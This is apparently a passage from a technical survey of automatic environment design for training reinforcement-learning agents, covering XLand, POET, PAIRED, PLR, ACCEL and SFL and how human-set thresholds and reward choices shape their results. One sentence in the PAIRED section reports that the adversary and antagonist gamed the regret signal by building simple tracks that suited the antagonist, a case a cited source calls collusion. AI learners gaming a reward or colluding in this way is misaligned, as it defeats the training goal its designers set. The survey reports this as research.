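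| No selection of training tasks | 65% |

They removed the components one after another, so the three drops aren't strictly comparable. Still, having a filter seems to have mattered considerably more than letting an algorithm tune it. In a separate test at the start of training, agents with the filter and an added reward for exploration scored at least once in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps, while agents that lacked both learned nothing useful.

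The 30% drop shows that the agent's design also depends on the goal grammar. The custom network separately estimates how much reward the agent would get from pursuing each option, and shifts its attention to an option that looks better than the goal as a whole. This works because the grammar joins options with "or", so a goal is worth at least as much as its best option. The network would lose that advantage in an environment with another kind of goal.

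### Tests that a human could pass

The final agent scored on at least one step in 95% of the test tasks. Its median normalised score was 112%. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against other trained agents, not perfect play. Stooke and colleagues then examined the tasks in which no agent had ever scored. Nearly all of them required the agent to make the other player hold something or stand on a particular floor, and in one a physics fault had put the object out of reach. They judged these tasks impossible even for a human and removed them. The final agent scored in every remaining task, so the abstract reports reward in every "humanly solvable" evaluation level.

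This claim is weaker than it sounds, because an agent scores if it spends just one step out of 900 in a rewarded state. The tasks judged impossible were also removed after the agent had failed them, and whether such a task is impossible depends on who the other player is. Two of the hand-written tests, Make Follow Easy and Make Follow Hard, require the agent to lead another player, whose policy is to follow it, onto a certain floor. The agent earned no reward in either. After about 30 minutes of extra training on the easier one, it succeeded consistently.

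The agent never scored in six of the 42 hand-written tests. These six were the two tasks about following, one about herding another player, one about finding a cube that the agent could see but had to reach indirectly, and two that required using objects as tools. A person considered each of these a basic skill, but the generator had rarely or never produced a situation that required it. Without the hand-written tests, readers would have seen only the agent's near-perfect record on generated ones.

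The same tests also gave the best evidence that XLand could produce behaviour its designers hadn't put in. In one episode the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a higher floor in a world with no ramp. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. No goal in XLand refers to a slab or a ramp made of objects. The physics allowed this behaviour, and nobody had listed everything the physics allowed. One success after apparently random throwing is weak evidence of planning, though, and the agent failed in tests that needed several ramps.

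### XLand 2.0: rules that change the world

In the original XLand, games differ only in their goals, and objects behave the same way in every game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced XLand 2.0, in which each game can have its own rules for how objects react with one another. The paper also introduced AdA, an agent that learns these rules by experimenting.

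Each law, or production rule, consists of a condition and a list of new objects. With the rule near(yellow sphere, black cube) → purple cube, bringing the two objects together makes them vanish and a purple cube appear. The task can hide a whole rule from the agent, or only one of its objects or its relation. The agent gets several trials at the same task and keeps its memory between them, so it can use the early trials to work out the rules.

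Bauer and colleagues added production rules, which let them simplify the grammar of goals. A goal is now a single condition or its negation, without "and" or "or". They also dropped floors from the vocabulary, added a relation for touching, and replaced the slab with a wall. The production rules let a task require a sequence of steps, which the first grammar couldn't express. If the goal needs a black cube and none exists, the player has to make one, perhaps from objects that it also has to make.

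The program builds a single-player game backwards, starting from a randomly drawn goal. It then adds one to four rules that the player must trigger to obtain the objects in the goal. It places the ingredients for the first rule in the world, together with up to ten irrelevant objects. Finally, it adds dead ends, which are rules that use up needed objects and produce useless ones, so that an agent can't succeed by triggering everything it finds. In a hand-written example called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player must hold a black cube, which one hidden rule creates, while another hidden rule destroys the ingredients.

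Bauer and colleagues estimate that the space contains at least 10^40 tasks. The agent trained on a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The games all follow the same recipe of chain, irrelevant objects and dead ends, a similarity that isn't visible in the task counts. Still, agents trained on a smaller pool of 200 million tasks did worse on new tasks, and the difference was greater for a larger network.

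AdA's filter resembles the original one, but its control policy does nothing instead of acting at random. Bauer and colleagues compared this filter with uniform sampling and with a method that keeps the tasks on which the agent's estimated regret is highest. The filter and the regret-based method both clearly beat uniform sampling, and the regret-based method did best, particularly when the agent had many trials. The tasks selected by both methods grew more complex over time, although neither explicitly selects for complexity.

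To compare AdA with people, Bauer and colleagues wrote 30 single-player tasks and recruited 100 human players, who first practised on 23 others. AdA's median score improved about as fast as theirs over repeated trials. The exceptions again reflect what the generator tends to produce. AdA couldn't solve a task that humans could, in which one object has to be used as a tool to move another, a situation that Bauer and colleagues note is extremely rare in XLand. In early trials with human demonstrations, watching a person play helped AdA on some tasks but couldn't make up for what the training distribution lacked.

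The 30 tasks were not a completely independent test either. AdA never trained on them, but Bauer and colleagues ranked candidate agents by their performance on hand-written tasks and used the ranking to choose the training settings for their best agent. The comparison with humans may therefore overstate AdA's ability somewhat. Dennis and colleagues had used separate environments to choose settings in the maze experiments described in the introduction.

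### XLand-MiniGrid: the grammar without the physics

DeepMind didn't release XLand, and training AdA took about five weeks on 64 specialised processors, so few others could check which of these choices mattered. In *XLand-MiniGrid*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the system of rules and goals in a two-dimensional grid that can run millions of steps per second. They published the code, including the script that generates the tasks.

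| | XLand | XLand 2.0 | XLand-MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 3D with physics | 3D with physics | flat grid |
| Goal | several conditions with "and", "or", "not" | one condition or its negation | one condition |
| Laws of the world | the same in every task | vary, often partly hidden | vary, hidden |
| Objects | 3 colours, 4 shapes | 3 colours, 4 shapes | 10 colours, 7 tile types |
| Source of tasks | generated during training | pool of 25 billion | sets of 1 or 3 million |

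The agent in XLand-MiniGrid can move, turn, pick up, put down and toggle. In the standard experiments it doesn't see the goal, whereas AdA does. Each task is a tree with the goal at its root, and each rule below the goal makes an object that the rule above needs. A rule takes at most two objects, so the tree can branch in two at each point, and a game can have up to 18 rules. Each object exists only once, so after a wrong combination the agent can no longer reach the goal in that trial.

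Some settings reflect the designers' judgement about what the agent should learn. Nikulin and colleagues limit a trial to three steps per grid cell, or 243 steps on a nine-by-nine grid, so that an agent can't solve a task by brute force on every trial without using its memory. They also offer four grades of task, from "trivial", where the goal needs no rules, to "high". They explain that higher grades are more diverse and, because the trees get deeper, harder on average. Comparing agents across grades therefore means changing both diversity and difficulty.

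XLand-MiniGrid has 70 combinations of colour and shape, a larger vocabulary of objects than either version of XLand, but its objects can do less. They can't roll, fall or lean against a ledge. They do only what the rules specify, so an agent couldn't discover that an object works as a ramp unless somebody had written a rule for ramps.

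## Letting environments mutate: POET and its thresholds

XLand's generator assembles each task from a vocabulary that people wrote. POET, which Wang and colleagues developed at Uber AI Labs, instead starts with one level of flat ground and creates every later level by making small random changes to an existing one. The levels are obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged robot. Each course has its own agent, which trains there and can also replace the agent on another course. People chose which obstacles can appear, how far one mutation can change them, and what score an agent needs before its course can be mutated to create new ones.

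### Novelty search

Two of POET's designers had earlier worked on robots in mazes. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) pointed out that rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal can trap them in a dead end near it, because the real route first leads away. Their algorithm, novelty search, ignores the goal and favours robots that behave differently from earlier ones. The first robots run into walls. After several have done so in different places, a robot has to avoid the walls to count as new, and eventually one reaches the goal.

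The algorithm scores a robot's behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours on record, μ₁ to μₖ:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

If a robot's behaviour is described only by where it stops, a robot that stops in an unvisited corner scores highly. Somebody has to choose that description, and Lehman and Stanley write that the novelty measure "must be fitted to the domain". If robots were described by their average speed, the same algorithm would reward unusual speeds instead.

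In their harder maze, novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt and the goal-based method almost always failed. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) similarly reports that in the most deceptive of its mazes, novelty search found the goal in 48 of 100 runs and goal-based search in none. People designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results are weak evidence about tasks in which getting closer to the goal usually helps.

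POET applies the same preference for novelty to the courses, while each agent still trains for reward on its own course.

### The robot, the reward and the obstacles

The robot has a hull and two legs with four motorised joints, and it senses the ground ahead with ten rangefinders. At each step it receives

130 × Δx − 5 × Δ(hull angle) − 0.00035 × torque

where Δx is the distance it moved forward. The other two terms encourage it to keep its hull straight and its motors quiet. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt, as does reaching the finish or running out of time after 2,000 steps. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the finish with at least 230 points. Wang and colleagues picked 230 because they had observed that walkers with this score were reasonably efficient.

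They adapted the course from an existing test environment, Bipedal Walker Hardcore, and described it with five features:

| Feature | Initial value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 | 10.0 |

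POET represents stump height, gap width and step height as ranges. On a course with a gap range of 0.4 to 1.2, the generator draws the width of each gap uniformly from that range, and a stored seed makes the draws repeatable. POET can't produce a moving platform or a low ceiling, however long it runs.

### One round of POET

POET trains every agent with evolution strategies, a method that makes 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's network, runs them on the course and shifts the network towards the copies that did well. At regular intervals, POET also creates new courses and tries to move agents between existing ones.

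A course may reproduce once its agent scores at least 200. POET picks eligible parents at random, changes some or all of their features, and repeats this until it has 512 children. Each child starts with a copy of its parent's agent. If that copy scores below 50 or above 300 on the child, POET discards the child as too hard or too easy. Wang and colleagues call this test the minimal criterion.

Usually more children pass than POET has room for, and the paper gives two accounts of which ones it admits. Wang and colleagues' explanation of the algorithm gives priority to the most novel children, but their account of the experiments gives priority to those with the lowest scores. The pseudocode in the supplement uses novelty. It removes children whose scores fall outside the 50 to 300 band, sorts the rest by novelty alone and works down the list. For each child, it tests every active agent, both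 unchanged and after one training step on the child, and keeps the best. It then checks the band again, admits the child if it passes, and stops when it reaches the limit for that round. Wang, Stanley and Clune (2019) also describe filtering and then ranking by novelty in *POET*, Uber's announcement of the method. The rule given with the experiments would always favour the hardest courses the agents can manage, while the pseudocode will also admit a fairly easy course if nothing like it has appeared before.

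POET measures a course's novelty as the average distance between its feature values and those of the five nearest courses among all it has ever admitted. The printed formula uses the raw values, so a single mutation counts as 0.4 if it moves one end of the gap range but 0.2 if it moves one end of the stump range. POET therefore treats the change in gaps as twice as novel. Rescaling the features would change which courses it prefers.

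POET keeps 20 courses active and retires the oldest when it needs room, whether or not its agent has solved it. For transfers, it tests all the other active agents on each course, again both unchanged and after one training step. If the best of them outscores the course's current agent, a copy replaces that agent.

### From flat ground to gaps

A small example with gaps as the only obstacle shows how the thresholds work. The scores are invented except for 298, which the agent on flat ground had reached after 400 iterations in one real run.

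At 298 points the flat course is eligible to reproduce. The first mutation of a feature always sets it to its initial value, so every child has gaps from 0.0 to 0.8 wide, and the 512 children differ only in their seeds. Suppose the parent's agent scores 210 on one of them. POET admits it, and training then raises the score to 280. At the next opportunity this course has children of its own:

| Gap range of child | Score of inherited agent | Best score after trying other agents | Result |
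|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.4 | 305 | not tried | rejected as too easy |
| 0.0 to 1.2 | 190 | 310 | rejected at the second check |
| 0.4 to 1.2 | 140 | 165 | admitted, if novel enough |
| 0.4 to 1.2, with a wide gap near the start | 35 | not tried | rejected as too hard |

The child with gaps up to 1.2 looked suitably difficult for the agent that inherited it, but it was already easy for another agent, perhaps one that had learned to jump elsewhere. The admitted child can reproduce only after its agent improves from 165 to 200. That is below the 230 needed to solve a course, so POET can build on courses it hasn't yet solved.

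The lower threshold also interacts with the penalty for falling. Suppose a complete course is worth about 300 points, earned at an even rate. An agent that falls loses 100 points, so it must cover half the course to finish with 50. An agent that stops at an obstacle and stays there needs to cover only a sixth. The same child environment can therefore pass if the parent's agent stops at an obstacle and fail if the agent tries to cross it and falls, which is probably unintended. Dennis and colleagues later criticised POET's dependence on thresholds set by hand.

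The size of the mutation steps also limits how quickly courses can get harder. Increasing the widest gap from 0.8 to 6.0, the width at which Wang and colleagues start to call a course challenging, takes at least 13 more mutations.

### Could simpler training have solved the same courses?

Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new agents directly on them with the same learning method. The best scores from five attempts of up to 16,000 training steps were 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps, far below the required 230. The agents had learned to walk up to an obstacle and stop. One put a foot in the first wide gap and balanced there until time ran out.

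Freezing avoids the 100-point penalty, so the reward formula contributes to this failure, and direct training might have worked better with a milder penalty. The choice of courses also favours POET, since they all came from the set it had already solved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons need some analysis after the fact, because an open-ended algorithm has no target in advance.

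A stronger comparison gave the new agent a curriculum. The agent began on flat ground, and each time it reached 200 points, every obstacle feature either stayed the same or moved one mutation step closer to the target course. The agent had as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and all its ancestors. Agents trained this way often reached the easier targets but failed on the harder ones.

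"Easier" and "harder" refer to a scale that Wang and colleagues devised. It has three conditions: stumps up to at least 2.4, gaps up to at least 6.0, and roughness of at least 4.5. A course is challenging if it meets one of them, very challenging if it meets two and extremely challenging if it meets all three. The thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in Bipedal Walker Hardcore, so stumps a fifth taller than in that environment count as much as ground four and a half times rougher. Only the top of each range matters, so a course with mostly narrow gaps can still meet the gap condition. Courses rated harder did take POET longer to solve, with averages of 638, 1,180 and 2,178 iterations at the three levels.

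The curriculum could only add difficulty, whereas POET can also move an agent back to an easier course, which sometimes improves performance there. In one run, the agent on the flat course scored 298 by shuffling along with bent knees. The agent on a child course with low stumps inherited this gait, scored 207 and often tripped. It gradually learned to stand up and jump, and at iteration 1,175 POET copied it back to the flat course, where its upright walking eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues kept training the original flat-course agent without transfers, it reached only 309. A person designing a curriculum would be unlikely to think of training a robot on stumps to improve its walking on flat ground.

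Transfers were frequent. In each of three runs, POET made about 19,000 replacement attempts, and 49% to 54% of them succeeded. But each attempt tests all the other agents on a course, so the chance that any particular agent would do better was much lower. When Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfers turned off, it produced and solved no extremely challenging courses. This is better evidence that transfers matter than the success rate is, because it compares POET with and without them, although it still relies on the team's own difficulty scale.

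### Enhanced POET

The five features eventually run out of combinations that are both new and passable. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) replaced them with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The terrain starts out flat or gently sloping and can become more intricate as an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT alters the network's connections and occasionally adds a node. The courses include jagged, irregular shapes that the old features couldn't describe. Still, the network gives only one height for each position, which rules out tunnels and overhangs. People also chose the functions it can combine, including the sine, which tends to produce repeating hills.

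With no list of features to compare, POET also needed another measure of novelty. Wang and colleagues based it on how agents rank on a course. They run all current and archived agents on the course, clip very low and very high scores, and replace the scores with ranks scaled from −0.5 to 0.5. Suppose three agents score 290, 270 and 250 on flat ground, so their scaled ranks are (0.5, 0, −0.5). If they score 80, 120 and 240 among stumps, the order reverses to (−0.5, 0, 0.5), and the distance between the two courses is √2, or about 1.41. A rough course that lowers all three scores but keeps the same order is at distance 0 from flat ground, so it doesn't count as new even if it looks very different.

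This measure can be used in other kinds of environment without a list of their features. On the old courses, it needed about 82% more training computation than the hand-made measure to produce the same range of difficulty. Wang and colleagues describe it as independent of any information about the domain. That is true of the formula, but the rankings it uses are based on scores from a reward that people wrote. A heavier penalty for torque could reorder the agents and so change which courses count as new.

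Transfers also became stricter. A newcomer now has to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores both before and after a training step. The share of successful replacements fell from 50% to 22%, yet POET reached the same range of courses with about 80% of the computation. Many of the original replacements therefore probably came from lucky scores, and the 50% figure overstates how often training on one course helped with another.

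To measure progress, Wang and colleagues count the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for any agent produced so far and that POET later solved. For the original POET, this count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. For the enhanced version, it was still rising after 60,000 iterations, which took 12 days on 750 processor cores. They attribute the difference mainly to the terrain, but the two versions also use different algorithms. The count also depends on the thresholds for difficulty and success, so lowering the 230 points needed to solve a course could raise the count even if the agents were no more capable.

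Direct training and a hand-made curriculum again failed on most of the later courses. This time the curriculum started with flat ground and raised the terrain to the target's full height in steps of 2%. Wang and colleagues tried it with both evolution strategies and PPO, the algorithm used as Procgen's baseline.

The robot's body, the reward formula, the 230-point standard and the task of walking from left to right stayed fixed. Wang and colleagues expect even the richer terrain to run out of new courses that this robot can physically cross. The agents also remained specialists, each good at one kind of ground. Among the first 80 courses of one run, no agent could solve most of the courses besides its own, and many did poorly even on courses older than their own. POET produced a collection of agents, whereas XLand trained a single agent for all its tasks.

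### Changing the robot or the source of terrain

POET kept the size of the agent's network fixed. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) lets the network grow during training. It argues that a network of fixed size will eventually stop solving harder courses, and it reports better results than Enhanced POET.

Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021), in *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, let the size of the leg segments evolve, within 75% of the original dimensions. POET kept a wider variety of bodies than a flat course or a hand-made curriculum did, but the hand-made curriculum produced the best walkers on the hardest unfamiliar courses. It rotated quickly through flat ground, pits, rough terrain, stumps and stairs, which favoured robots that could cope with all of them. This result is compatible with the earlier failure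 of curricula, because Wang and colleagues tested whether a curriculum could reach one particular course, while Stensby and colleagues tested performance on courses that no agent had seen. Stensby and colleagues add that their runs were too short for POET to reach difficult terrain.

Their settings show how a threshold can stay in use after the reasons for it no longer apply. They kept the thresholds of 200 points for reproduction and 50 to 300 for admission, although the robots' legs now varied and the time limit was 1,000 steps, half the original. A score that indicates competent walking with standard legs may be unattainable with very short ones.

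Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate terrain in *LLM-POET*. They built courses for soft robots by hand, wrote a caption for each one and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the pairs, so that a request such as "difficult environment with mountains" returns a grid of blocks. To mutate a course, the system sends the same request again or has a language model alter the wording. The model could also generate "spiky" terrain, although none of the captions contained that word. People's ideas about what makes terrain difficult thus entered through the captions and the model's general training, whereas in the original POET they entered through a table of step sizes.

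Aki and colleagues measured how much better POET's agents did on each course than agents trained only on that course. The average advantage was 0.83 with Enhanced POET's terrain networks and 1.11 with the language model, which is 34% higher. Each figure has a margin of 0.42, which is larger than the difference between them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model helped.

### POET's successors in 2025 and 2026

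Recent surveys treat POET as a starting point. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025) calls it foundational for work that evolves a robot's body, controller and surroundings together, but describes that work as "not yet a unified methodology". *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) places it first in a line of work that now includes environments for language-model agents. In these environments, a program varies the available tools and database contents instead of gaps and stumps. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that environments for such agents adjust their difficulty and rules as the agents improve.

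The reward was the largest part of POET that people still designed, and Wang and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that a later version might evolve it. *Habitats*, a Google DeepMind system (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026), evolves the reward while keeping the environment fixed. Each member of the population pairs a reward function, written as a short program, with an agent trained on it. One language model proposes changes based on how the whole population is doing, and another writes the new reward code.

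Habitats tests every agent on every reward, much as POET tests agents on each other's courses. If another agent does better on a course, POET replaces the course's agent. Habitats drops both the reward and its agent unless that agent scores higher on the reward than all the others and higher than random behaviour. Because this rule compares agents with one another, it needs no thresholds like POET's 50 and 300. In tests on a card game and three simulated control tasks, the final agents were 1.8 times as diverse, by the system's own measure, as those from a version without the planning model.

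Bolouri and colleagues still chose the environments, the information that reward code can read, the instructions to the language models and the amount of training each new agent gets. The training budget does some of the filtering that thresholds do in POET, because a reward that is slow to learn may lose its place to an agent trained for something else. With a larger budget, some of the rewards that Habitats discarded might have survived.

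## Choosing what an automatic designer should maximise: PAIRED and its successors

POET's designers set by hand the range of scores that made a course worth keeping. In 2020 Dennis and colleagues proposed an alternative, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), in which a neural network builds the levels and earns reward when the agent does worse on them than it could have done. PAIRED needs no such range, but somebody still has to decide what the level builder should maximise, and researchers have revised that decision several times since.

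### Three learners and one score

PAIRED starts from what Dennis and colleagues call an underspecified environment. The developer fixes everything except the values of the free parameters Θ (described in the introduction), which the algorithm sets.

In the maze experiments the grid measures 15 by 15 cells, and a border of walls leaves 169 cells free. Three networks learn at the same time:

- The adversary builds the level. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls.
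- The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train.
- The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same levels.

Regret is the best return achievable on a level minus the return the agent gets. Nobody knows the best achievable return on an arbitrary maze, so PAIRED substitutes the antagonist's:

Regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist)

where U is the return. Both agents attempt each level several times, and to reduce noise the estimate takes the antagonist's best return and the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number and the protagonist learns to lower it.

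Reaching the goal is worth 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), and failing is worth 0. With a limit of 250 steps and some invented results, the adversary would earn the following:

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled in on all sides | fails, 0 | fails, 0 | 0 |
| Nearly empty room | 10 steps, 0.96 | 10 steps, 0.96 | 0 |
| Short detour | 25 steps, 0.91 | fails, 0 | 0.91 |
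| Long maze | 150 steps, 0.46 | fails, 0 | 0.46 |

An unsolvable level earns the adversary nothing, because the antagonist fails on it too. The adversary earns the most from the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist has learned to take detours, the adversary has to find something harder, which produces a curriculum. But the preference for easy levels comes from the speed bonus, which a person wrote into the reward. With a flat reward of 1 and no discounting, the detour and the long maze would earn the adversary the same reward.

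### Laplace, Wald and Savage

Decision theorists have long studied how to choose when the probabilities of the possible circumstances are unknown, a problem they call deciding under ignorance. A developer who trains an agent for unknown levels faces the same problem, and Dennis and colleagues matched three training methods to three classical rules:

- Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all circumstances as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average.
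- Worst-case training, in which the adversary simply tries to minimise the agent's return, corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. It picks the policy whose worst result is least bad.
- PAIRED corresponds to Savage's minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The rules can give different results even in a tiny example. Suppose there are four levels and three policies, slow routes earn less than fast ones, and a policy that moves without reaching the goal loses 1 point.

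| Policy | Open room 1 | Open room 2 | Maze | Sealed goal | Average | Worst | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 100 |
| Run straight at the goal | 100 | 100 | −1 | −1 | **49.5** | −1 | 61 |
| Follow the walls | 60 | 60 | 60 | −1 | 44.75 | −1 | **40** |

Laplace's rule selects running straight. Wald's rule selects staying still, because every other policy loses a point on the sealed level. Savage's rule selects following the walls, the only policy that reaches the goal on every level where it can be reached.

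Laplace's choice depends on how often each kind of level occurs. If the designer removes one open room, following the walls has the best average. Savage's choice stays the same because regret doesn't depend on frequency, but it does change with the size of the rewards. If a heavier time penalty cuts each reward of 60 to 30, the wall-follower's largest regret rises to 70 and the runner's falls to 31, so Savage's choice becomes the runner, which fails in the maze.

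Dennis and colleagues also proved a more general result: in a finite environment, any ranking of policies that meets two conditions can be reproduced by some rule for choosing levels based on the policy. The ranking must never prefer one policy to another if the other's worst result is better than the first's best, and it must treat policies with the same certain outcome as equal. Anyone who picks a curriculum therefore also picks an attitude to risk, even if they don't intend to.

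Their success theorem gives the conditions under which minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds on every solvable level:

- Every return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread among successes, and also larger than the spread among failures.
- Some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

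The policy in the third condition always has a regret smaller than the gap, because on a solvable level it can lose no more than the spread among successes. A policy that fails on even one solvable level has a maximum regret at least as large as the gap. The policy with the smallest maximum regret therefore succeeds on every solvable level.

The payoff table meets these conditions, with successes between 60 and 100, failures between −1 and 0, and a gap of 60. The heavier time penalty breaks the second condition because it widens the spread among successes to 70 and shrinks the gap to 30. The reward in PAIRED's maze experiments also breaks it. A success there is worth between 0.1 and almost 1 and a failure is worth 0, so the spread is nearly 0.9 and the gap only 0.1. A designer could get the guarantee by replacing the 0.9 in the reward formula with a number below 0.5, at least if discounting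 is ignored.

The theorem also concerns the ideal policy, which training may never find. A second proof shows that the protagonist ends up with a minimax regret policy if the adversary and antagonist coordinate perfectly and the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can gain by changing only its own behaviour. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that such training may not converge. Adaptive curricula in general have this difficulty. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) explains that the agent's behaviour determines the next levels, which in turn determine its next behaviour, so the learning problem keeps changing.

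### The maze results and the choices PAIRED kept

In the two hardest of the human-designed test mazes, Dennis and colleagues measured these success rates, over ten trials for each of five training runs:

| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case training | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED's levels prepared its agents better, although nobody had described a maze to the adversary. However, the levels used to tune the training settings included another maze and another labyrinth.

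The zeros for domain randomization are also weaker evidence against random levels than they seem. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), agents trained on random mazes for about 3.9 billion steps solved a test level called Labyrinth 51% of the time. Published comparisons from 2021 and 2022 used 250 to 350 million steps. Much of the early advantage of designed levels may therefore have been that agents learned faster on them.

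PAIRED doesn't need score thresholds like those Dennis and colleagues criticised in POET, because the comparison between the two agents adjusts the difficulty. PAIRED kept the other human choices, such as the grid size, the 50-wall limit, the agent's five-by-five-cell view and the reward formula.

PAIRED also added a design choice, which is how the adversary places objects. In an alternative version, the adversary went through the 169 cells in order and put a wall, the goal, the agent or nothing in each. This allowed many more walls, and so a larger level space, but the average length of the mazes that agents solved fell from about 15 steps to about 2. This is probably because an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Neither agent then succeeds, the regret stays at zero, and the adversary gets no information about how to improve. Dennis and colleagues advise designers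 to ensure that even a random adversary can produce solvable levels. PAIRED therefore still needs a suitable base distribution, which the untrained adversary provides.

Using an antagonist can also reward the adversary for making simple levels. If the antagonist has learned to turn left at junctions and the protagonist to turn right, the adversary can earn reward indefinitely with simple levels whose goal is on the left. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a car-racing game, PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes PAIRED among its cases and describes the agents as having "learned to collude".

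### Selecting random levels and editing them

Jiang and colleagues showed that a system can do without both the antagonist and the trained level builder. They analysed and improved an existing method, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), in which an ordinary random generator supplies the levels and the algorithm only decides which ones the agent should play again. With the settings that Mead and colleagues used, a round of PLR works as follows:

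1. With probability 0.5, the generator draws a new random level. The agent plays it, and the algorithm estimates the agent's regret.
2. If the estimate is high enough, the level enters a buffer of 8,000 levels, replacing the lowest-scoring one when the buffer is full.
3. Otherwise the agent replays a level from the buffer. The chance of each is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the top level comes up about twice as often as the second, with an adjustment in favour of levels it hasn't played for a while.

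In the original version, the agent learned from both new random levels and replayed ones. Jiang and colleagues proved that if a fraction p of training uses the highest-regret levels and the rest uses random ones, the resulting policy's largest regret is, at equilibrium, within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at 0.5, that margin is 1, the whole range, so any policy would satisfy the guarantee. Their remedy, Robust PLR, trains the agent only on replayed levels and uses new ones just for scoring. Although the agent trains on less data, it did better on mazes and racing tracks that people had designed.

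Without an antagonist, the algorithm has to estimate regret from the agent alone. Two formulas became standard:

- Positive value loss (PVL) is the average of max(Aₜ, 0) over the steps of an attempt, where Aₜ measures how much better things went from step t than the agent had predicted.
- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the average of R_max − V(sₜ), where R_max is the agent's highest return so far on that level and V(sₜ) is its prediction at step t. If it once scored 0.9 and now predicts 0.3 on average, the estimate is 0.6.

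PLR can select only from the levels its random generator produces. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) introduced ACCEL, which adds mutation similar to POET's. Their maze generator produces empty rooms. ACCEL copies levels that the agent has just replayed, adds or removes a few blocks at random, sometimes moves the goal, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is high. It trains one agent instead of the population POET needs, and has no equivalent of POET's limits of 50 and 300 points. On POET's obstacle courses, ACCEL reached similar complexity with less than 0.05% of POET's training steps.

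The method assumes that regret changes smoothly, so that a small edit to a useful level usually gives another useful level. One extra block can break this assumption by sealing off the goal.

Across the hand-designed test mazes, ACCEL's agents succeeded almost every time, while PLR's succeeded less than 80% of the time. But the two methods also used different base distributions. PLR drew levels with 0 to 60 blocks, whereas ACCEL started with none, so the result alone can't show how much of the gain came from editing levels and how much from starting with easy ones.

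### Estimates that reward the wrong levels

Researchers had assumed that PVL and MaxMC were reasonable estimates of regret. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No Regrets*, using a simulated robot that steers around obstacles with laser range readings. They collected 2,500 levels, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and compared each level's score with its learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. Learnability peaks at 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, falls to 0.09 at success rates of 10% or 90%, and is zero for levels the agent always or never solves.

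MaxMC showed no correlation with learnability and a slight one with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as highly as useful ones. The agent therefore spent much of its training on levels from which it could learn little more. Both formulas probably perform poorly because they rely on the agent's predictions, which are poor when it sees only a small part of its surroundings.

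Rutherford and colleagues proposed measuring learnability directly. By default, their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), generates 5,000 random levels, runs the agent on them and keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p). The agent then trains for 50 updates on batches of 256 levels, half from this set and half newly generated at random, after which SFL selects a new set. SFL beat PLR and domain randomization in every environment they tried, and beat ACCEL wherever they compared the two.

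They also tested whether the problem was regret itself or only the estimates of it. In the robot task, they restricted the generator to solvable levels and used 1 − p as the score, which is close to true regret when an attempt either succeeds or fails. This version performed as well as SFL, but it performed poorly without the restriction because impossible levels scored highest. Regret therefore works as an objective if the designer knows which levels are solvable, whereas SFL doesn't require that knowledge.

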